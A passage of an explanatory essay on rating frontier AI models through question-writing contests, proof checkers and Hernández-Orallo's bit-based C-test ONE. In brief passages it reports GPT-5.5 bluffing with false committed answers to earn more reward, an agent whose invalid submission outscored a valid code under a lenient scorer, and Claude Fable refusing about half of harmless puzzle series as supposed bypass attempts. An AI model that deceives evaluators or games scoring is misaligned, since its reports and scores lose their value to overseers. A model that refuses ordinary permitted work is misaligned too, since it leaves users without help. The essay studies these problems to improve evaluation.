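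In the program version of the trial, 87% of commitments matched what the program returned, but the false ones earned 2.4 times the reward of the honest ones. GPT-5.5, the winner, was the least honest author. According to arxiviq, it committed to a false answer 41% of the time and alternated between true and false answers to nearly identical programs.

If authors can lie in their commitments, both sides' scores depend partly on bluffing. Solvers don't see the commitment before they answer, so a lie can divide them only through the author's reputation. Suppose a program plainly returns "yes", and all five solvers can tell. If the author has always been honest, they all say 95% and the author earns nothing. If it has lied before, perhaps three say 95% and two hedge at 50%. The author then earns 0.19, although the solvers understood the program equally well. If the commitment was false, the three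 trusting solvers lose 0.90 each and the two suspicious ones lose 0.25 each.

Lying may not account for the whole difference in reward. By these figures, GPT-5.5 made more than a quarter of the false commitments, so its skill at writing divisive programs would raise the average reward for false commitments. Some false commitments may also be honest mistakes about programs that confused even their authors. Comparing the same author's true and false commitments on similar programs would help separate these effects.

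For programs, a simple remedy is to run the program and score the solvers against its real output. SepaRank was also meant to work for plain-language questions, which have no output to check. Solvers can protect themselves there only by learning which authors to distrust. In a separate run with reasoning turned on, one author asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". In response, Qwen 3.7 Max answered 50% to that author's later questions. If every solver did so, the author would earn nothing.

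Honest and helpful models can do badly in this contest. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-best accuracy as a solver but came fifth overall in the program version. It put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, which made them easy to solve. Models can also copy one another's questions, because every model sees the earlier rounds. In the plain-language version, duplicates rose from 3% of questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

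### An answer that stands until someone finds an error

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, keep people as the final judges but give them much smaller questions to decide. Hardly anyone can confirm that a 50-page proof is right. If a rival model claims that one particular step divides by zero, a person can check just that step. In their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, an answer counts as correct unless a challenger shows a specific flaw. A contest between an author and a solver has four stages:

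1. The author writes a question and its own answer. All the other models may attack either one, and a successful attack removes the question.
2. The solver gives an answer. If it gives up, the author wins.
3. The author accepts the answer or points to an error, or to a gap that makes the answer impossible to check. The solver may defend itself.
4. Models that are not involved vote on the challenge. If they disagree, people decide.

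The first stage removes questions like "What number am I thinking of?" but would keep a factoring puzzle, because the question is clear and the author's answer is correct.

One fit then rates the models in both roles. The chance that the solver wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β − α − δ.

Here β is the solver's strength, α is the author's strength, and δ is the extra difficulty of the question. A solver with β = 2 facing an author with α = 1 and a question with δ = 0.5 wins 62% of the time. The author's strength combines skill at writing hard questions with skill at spotting errors. The results can't separate the two, since a solver may win either because the question was easy or because the author missed a mistake in the answer.

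Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The four strongest succeeded in all 44, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. After the researchers removed invalid questions, 1,897 results remained, of which 1,226 were wins for the solver. The solver ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three mathematics contests. Ratings fitted to part of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the rest. Always predicting a win for the solver would have been right 65% of the time.

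People had to settle only 61 claims in the main trial. Including earlier trials, they judged 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. The judges all had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science and could use AI models for help.

### Judges weaker than the players

Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with weak models such as GPT-3.5 to simulate a future in which people are much weaker than the models. The rankings hardly changed, but this is limited evidence that much weaker judges are reliable, because 61 verdicts could not have changed eight models' ratings very much, whoever gave them.

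A second check used the judgments of GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all eight players, as a stand-in for the truth. By this standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but 95% of its verdicts as a critic were right. This supports the idea that finding an error is easier than avoiding one. The check requires a model stronger than the ones being tested, so it can't be used on the strongest model.

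Model judges have known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Marro and colleagues expect style to matter less when a judge rules on one specific claim instead of a whole answer. That seems likely, though a single wrong claim can still be persuasive.

Errors that no critic notices are a bigger problem. GPT-5.4 checked pairs of surviving answers to the same question for contradictions, which show that at least one answer is wrong. It found 160 among 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% in pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% between any two of the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors go unnoticed as models improve. But two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, and strong language models could share blind spots, as KataGo and its self-play opponents did.

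The method assumes that a wrong answer contains a short, checkable piece of evidence against it. This is often true in mathematics and programming. Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method could work for creative writing or policy analysis, where an answer can be poor without containing a false statement.

### Puzzles and problems checked by machine

A machine can referee if the questions have answers it can check. In The Token Games, two models take turns writing puzzles as short computer programs, and the solver has to find an input that makes the program return "true". The setter must also supply a working input, or it loses the round. The setter scores if only its own input works, and the round is a draw if both inputs work.

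In the larger of Henniger and Poesia's trials, 18 models wrote 714 puzzles each. They got their own puzzles wrong 28% of the time, their opponents solved 56% of the puzzles, and they scored on the remaining 16%.

Running the program shows whether an input works but doesn't reveal a hidden key. The two strongest puzzle authors, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, favored hashing and cipher puzzles, which use calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Henniger and Poesia therefore had the models try to solve their own puzzles again without their notes. The opponent and the author both failed on only 5% of the valid puzzles.

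That 5% is significant because opponents failed on only about 23% of valid puzzles. The models that wrote the puzzles therefore failed to re-solve more than a fifth of those that had won them a point. Henniger and Poesia attribute this to genuine difficulty, but puzzles with hidden keys would produce the same pattern.

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems apiece, each with a single number or formula as its answer. A program compared each solver's answer with the problem-writer's. If they differed, a model was used to judge whether the problem made sense and which answer was right.

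They chose GPT-5.4 for this, which was also the top-rated solver in the contest. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, another contestant, repeated the job on 414 problems, the two agreed 97.5% of the time on whether to exclude a problem. The two models chose different answers only twice, and each was wrong once. However, no model rechecks a problem if every solver repeats its author's mistake.

This contest is close to an engine pool because strong new models write harder questions. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. But 39% of all the problems were answered correctly by every solver, so those problems could not be used to tell which solver was stronger.

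The overall winner depended on how Xu and colleagues weighted writing questions against solving them. GPT-5.4 was the best solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro the best author. With equal weights, Gemini came first, by 1919 to 1870. If solving had counted for three quarters of the total, GPT-5.4 would have been narrowly ahead.

### A proof checker as referee

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects it otherwise. This check doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof or being able to find one. Lean can therefore be used to decide between two players that are both far better than any person, just as the rules of chess can.

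*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using calculus, on 12 August 2026. By 1 September the same family of models had tried all of them and newly proved or disproved nine. Lean has checked those nine results. The model had given itself at least a 50% chance on every conjecture, so its confidence would have been a poor substitute for independent checking.

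Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. If the formal statement accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a valid but worthless proof. The researchers therefore also checked that the two statements matched.

Marro and colleagues share this concern about formal statements and add that much important work is hard to express formally at all. Lean can check a proof that nobody has read, so they seem wrong to argue that when a formal proof is too long for people to inspect, we have to trust the AI that wrote it. People do still need to understand the statement and the definitions it uses.

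Automatic referees with looser rules can score a wrong answer above a right one. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent searching for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect quantum computers from faults. The scoring program gave partial credit for near misses. A confirmed code of size 24 had scored 0.80, but the agent then submitted something of size 25 that was not a code, and it scored 0.8127.

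Nobody has a complete rule for what counts as winning at open-ended work. A program can check whether a research plan cites real papers and gets its sums right, but not whether its research question is worth asking. Carrying out the plan might reveal more, though that could take years. A contest limited to questions that machines can check therefore leaves out the open-ended work at which METR found models weaker.

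### What would hold the scale still

A good referee determines who won this year. Comparing this year's ratings with next year's also requires an anchor, and each scheme sets the start of its scale differently:

| Scheme | Referee | Start of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| SepaRank | The author's committed answer | The average score in each round is 0 |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | Models, then people | The average solver is at 0 |
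| The Token Games | Running the program | The alphabetically first model is at 1000 |
| MathDuels | A program, then a model | Grok 4.1 Fast is at 1500 as a solver |

The first two have no anchor from year to year. If all the models improved equally, their average scores would stay at zero. Changing the pool also shifts every model's score. Suppose testers replace the weakest of eight solvers with one rated 1,600 points higher. The average rises by 200 points, so recentering it at zero lowers the other seven solvers' scores by 200 points each, even though those solvers haven't changed.

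The Token Games has an anchor, but a new model whose name came earlier in the alphabet would replace it. MathDuels comes closest to the hobby chess list that fixes Shredder 13 at 3275, though its anchor, Grok 4.1 Fast, is already far behind. GPT-5.4 is rated 768 points higher as a solver, so its odds of solving any given problem are about 83 times as high.

A better plan would be to use a panel of frozen anchor models, like the one Costa recommends for benchmarks, and add new anchors as the strongest models get further ahead of the old ones. Testers would need to be able to store the models' weights. Marro and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3 Pro Preview out of a follow-up experiment because Google had retired it.

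Unlike a fixed test, a frozen model can keep writing new questions. If testers give it the same instructions every year, the questions should be about equally difficult, but later models can't have memorized the answers. Those models could still learn the frozen model's habits. For example, 81% of the puzzles that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for The Token Games involved manipulating individual bits, and a developer could train a new model on such puzzles.

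The judges and critics would have to stay the same too. Marro and colleagues welcome the fact that stronger critics can re-examine old answers, since this keeps old questions useful. But an answer that counted as a win in 2026 might become a loss in 2027, which doesn't happen to the result of a chess game. To distinguish progress by the solvers from progress by the critics, testers would have to run the old critics alongside the new ones.

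Freezing the models would not guarantee that a rating point keeps the same meaning. In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 is rated about 300 points above GPT-5.5, a gap that predicts GPT-5.4 will score 85% against GPT-5.5. The two models score nearly the same on Humanity's Last Exam and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Henniger and Poesia conclude that duels separate the best models more sharply than exams do.

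Another possible explanation is something like the spreading effect in computer chess. GPT-5.4 used hashing in 48% of its puzzles and may have won many of its points that way. Different specialties could also create cycles like the one in Go. Henniger and Poesia labeled the puzzles by topic, so researchers could leave out the hashing and cipher puzzles, rescore the duels and see how much of the 300-point gap remains.

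## Difficulty measured in bits

A panel of frozen models keeps a scale steady only while testers can still run those models. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies the measurement of intelligence at Cambridge and Valencia, has tried since the 1990s to take the unit of measurement from mathematics instead. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) rates the difficulty of each question in bits of information. A tester can estimate this difficulty before any person or model has solved the question, whereas a new test on Epoch's index has no difficulty rating until models have taken it.

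The questions are inverse problems, such as factoring a number or continuing a series, in which the solver sees a result and has to work out what produced it. Given 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, a solver has to discover the rule "add 1, then 2, then 3, and so on". Anyone who knows the rule can calculate that the next number is 16. A tester can therefore write a hard question by starting from the rule, even if they couldn't solve it from the series alone.

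### Program length and running time

The Kolmogorov complexity of a series is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "ab" have a low complexity, because a very short program will do. A million random letters have a high one, because the program has to contain nearly all of them. In symbols,

K(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) among programs p that print x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Nobody can calculate K in general. To be sure that no shorter program prints x, we would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever stop.

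Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, adds a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest ℓ(p) + log2 τ(p) among programs p that print x,

where τ(p) is the number of steps the program takes. A program that runs for too long now costs too much to matter, so the search can end. Suppose one program has 20 bits and takes 1,024 steps, while another has 24 bits and takes 4. The first is shorter, but its total is 30 bits and the second's is 26.

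The formula comes from a brute-force way of solving inverse problems, which runs every possible program side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A program of ℓ bits that needs τ steps finishes after about 2^ℓ × τ steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log2 τ, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the number of steps in the search.

### The original C-test

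In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt to build the C-test, a set of letter series of calculated difficulty. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes preliminary results in which people did worse on series with higher calculated difficulty, and their success correlated with their results on an IQ test.

The C-test included only series with one reasonable continuation. It excluded "a, b, b, c, c", for example, because two rules of about equal length continue it differently. The rule "the nth letter n times" gives c next, while "one a, then each letter twice" gives d. Showing a sixth letter would rule out one of them.

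A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages can change K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that Kt keeps this limit only if each machine can simulate the other in linear time. Even when the limit holds, it is weak for a short series, because the translator may be longer than the shortest program that prints the series.

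### A language model in place of the abstract machine

The original C-test used a minimal programming language with no built-in knowledge of the world, so a program that listed the months had to spell them all out. The new version, C-test ONE, uses a language model as the machine and English prompts as the programs, so "the months of the year" is a short program for the same list. The main reference model is Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters. It is far weaker than the models it helps to test, but its weights are public, so testers can keep a copy.

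A prompt's cost depends on how likely the reference model finds each token (a word or part of a word):

cost of p given t = −Σ log2 P(each token of p, given t and the tokens before it).

Here t is the part of the series that the solver sees. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/4, 1/32 and 1/2 cost 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 bits. The question's difficulty is then

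Kt = the smallest value of (cost of p given t) + log2 (tokens generated),

taken over all prompts p that lead the reference model to the right continuation. If it continues the series unaided, the prompt is empty and costs nothing.

### Certifying a question

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the rules and ran each one several times to check that it always gave the same series. One series cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: *1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday* and so on.

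The next step was to look for rival rules, which match the terms shown but continue differently. A rival disqualifies the series unless its length in bits exceeds that of the shortest correct rule by a required margin. The margin is the length of the shortest clause that adds an exception, which is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B. Without this margin, "the same rule, except for the next term" could count as a reasonable alternative.

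The simplest rule for the Michelin series measured 131.5 bits, so the series could pass only if every alternative measured more than 152.1 bits. Five terms were not enough, because a rule that repeated those five measured only 138.9 bits. With 13 terms, the simplest alternative measured 165.0 bits, so the series passed.

Finally, Qwen3-14B had to continue the series using a hint. Only four tastes appear in the first 13 terms, and the fifth taste is umami.

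| Hint | Cost in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Returned to "sweet" after four tastes |
| "basic tastes" | 30.8 | Made the same mistake |
| "5 basic tastes" | 31.6 | Got all 20 terms right |

The successful run used 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits and brings the difficulty to 41.8.

Of 151 series, 107 gave consistent results, 71 had no simple rival reading, and 51 were certified using Qwen3-14B. The search for rival readings can still miss some, and Hernández-Orallo later found that three of the 51 had a simpler reading. One began *1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb* and was meant to start again with *6 mary*, but the models being tested continued the nursery rhyme, which was the simpler reading.

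### Twelve models

Twelve models tried each series three times and had to give the next five terms without a mistake. Success fell steadily as the calculated difficulty rose:

| Difficulty in bits | Series | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

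The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67), but simpler measures came close. The number of characters in each rule as Gemini first wrote it gave −0.68, and the difficulty calculated without the running-time term gave −0.78. Runs were limited to 12,000 tokens, so this term could add at most 13.6 bits. The calculated difficulty had a clearer advantage with another reference model, Phi-4-reasoning, for which its correlation was −0.72 and the character count's was −0.36.

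A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about 160 bits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 87 bits. For the ten models that Epoch also rates, ability had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch index. As with the question-writing contests, some of that agreement arises because the models differ widely in strength.

First place is somewhat uncertain because another model probably wrote about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1. Fable refused 100 of its 213 attempts at the 71 series without a simple rival pattern, apparently because safety filters misclassified some of the stranger series as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version of Fable that passes refused requests to the other model. The Claude models' refusals were concentrated on the hard series, including eight of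 the ten above 190 bits.

### The window above the strongest model

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified series has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between these a "supra-intelligence window", where the test could measure models stronger than those available.

Only ten series fall in that range, and only one is above 303 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from 3% to 56%, so the true rate could be above one third. Five of the ten were never solved by any of the twelve models. We can't yet check whether a series rated 303 bits is harder than one rated 255 if every model fails both.

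The window also depends heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | Series certified | Hardest series | GPT-5.6 Sol falls below one third at | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 380 bits | 190 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | 187 bits | 178 bits | 9 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 190 bits | 283 bits | None |

A reference model can certify a series only if it can carry out the rule once someone has stated it. The weaker Qwen3-8B failed at this on the hard series, so it could not provide questions that challenged the best models.

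### A true zero but a movable unit

Unlike Elo ratings, bits have a natural zero, which is a question that takes no information and almost no time to answer. Kelvin differs from Celsius in the same way, because its zero is absolute zero rather than the freezing point of water.

If the zero is real, abilities measured with two reference models should be proportional, with no added constant. Hernández-Orallo fitted lines between the three sets of abilities and found constants of +7, +1 and −3 bits, all compatible with zero. The unit did change with the reference model. Abilities were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B. Two very weak models with abilities near zero helped keep the lines close to the origin, and the constants were less certain without them.

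The difficulty of an individual series varied much more between reference models than these averages suggest. One series reversed the names of the months, kept the first three letters and added a number, to give *yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5*. Qwen3-14B needed only the hint "Month names reversed", which gave a difficulty of 50 bits. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning needed the whole rule, which gave difficulties of 114 and 128 bits. The twelve models still ranked in nearly the same order whichever reference model was used, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

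A ratio of abilities also has no obvious meaning. Taken literally, GPT-5.6 Sol's 73-bit lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 means that it could handle a blind search about 10²² times as long. Neither model searches blindly, so this ratio is a poor measure of how much better GPT-5.6 Sol is. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing ability with the computing power used to train and run each model, which might give the unit a practical meaning.

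### Difficulties that can only fall

A calculated difficulty is an upper bound, because someone may still find a hint that takes fewer bits. For the months series, the testers calculated that "Months reversed" would take 1.5 fewer bits than the winning hint, but never tried it. The error can also be larger. Two series rated 237 and 242 bits turned out to be fairly easy, with the six strongest models succeeding in 78% and 61% of their attempts. The prompts used to certify those ratings spelled out lists such as the days of the week and the colors of the rainbow, when naming the lists might have been enough and taken fewer bits. A longer search did lower both ratings. If testers keep searching, the difficulties will drift downwards, and the models' measured abilities will fall with them even though the models haven't changed.

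Some series could be much harder than their rating suggests. Rules based on hashing, like many of the puzzles in The Token Games, are short, but a solver can infer almost nothing about them from the terms. This test excludes them because the reference model can't run programs or compute a hash by itself. They might be included if the reference model had better tools.

### What a hard series requires

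One of the series that no model solved pairs snooker balls with numbers: *red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71*. To get the fourth term, multiply its position, 4, by the value of the brown ball, also 4, and square the result to get 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13. Adding the position gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. If the result were even, it would also be halved. This series has a difficulty of 303 bits, mostly because someone has to state each arbitrary step. A hard problem in science may instead have a short answer that is difficult to find for other reasons.

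Good results on series may therefore be weak evidence of ability in research or judgment. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe a simple program for answering IQ-test questions that relied on most of them coming in a few formats. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, explain that IQ tests measure narrow abilities, which indicate broader ability in people but may not do so in machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence can't be reduced to a single linear quantity without making arbitrary choices.

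The correlation with Epoch's index shows that today's models that are better at series also tend to be better at other tasks. The correlation might not hold if developers started training models for the test, and they could generate unlimited practice series because the code is public.

Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test uses only series and that its material is in English and mostly from Western culture. *SuperARC*, another test based on the mathematics of complexity, is meant to remove culture altogether and describes itself as "human-agnostic". Hernández-Orallo objects that its sequences are mostly binary and may have more than one reasonable continuation.

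### Compared with exact references in games

Chess endgame tables are also narrow, but their results are exact, so no further search can change them. The answer to a series in C-test ONE is nearly as certain because it comes from running a known rule, but the difficulty of the series is only an estimate.

The test has more room to grow than a seven-piece table, because there is always a longer rule. But harder series will need a stronger reference model with its own unit, and testers will have to link the two scales through series that both models can certify. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning both certified the same 28 series. On Qwen3-14B's scale, half of these were at about 13 bits or less, and none was above 139 bits. Converting a difficulty of 300 bits from one scale to the other would mean extrapolating far beyond the shared series, much as SSDF had to do when it compared its newest programs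 with people.

Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as the next step, with difficulty based on the simplest strategy that plays well enough. That would test planning as well as pattern-finding, and the tester could use the rules of the game to check whether a strategy had worked. The method would be much harder to apply to a research plan, because the tester would have no known solution to start from.
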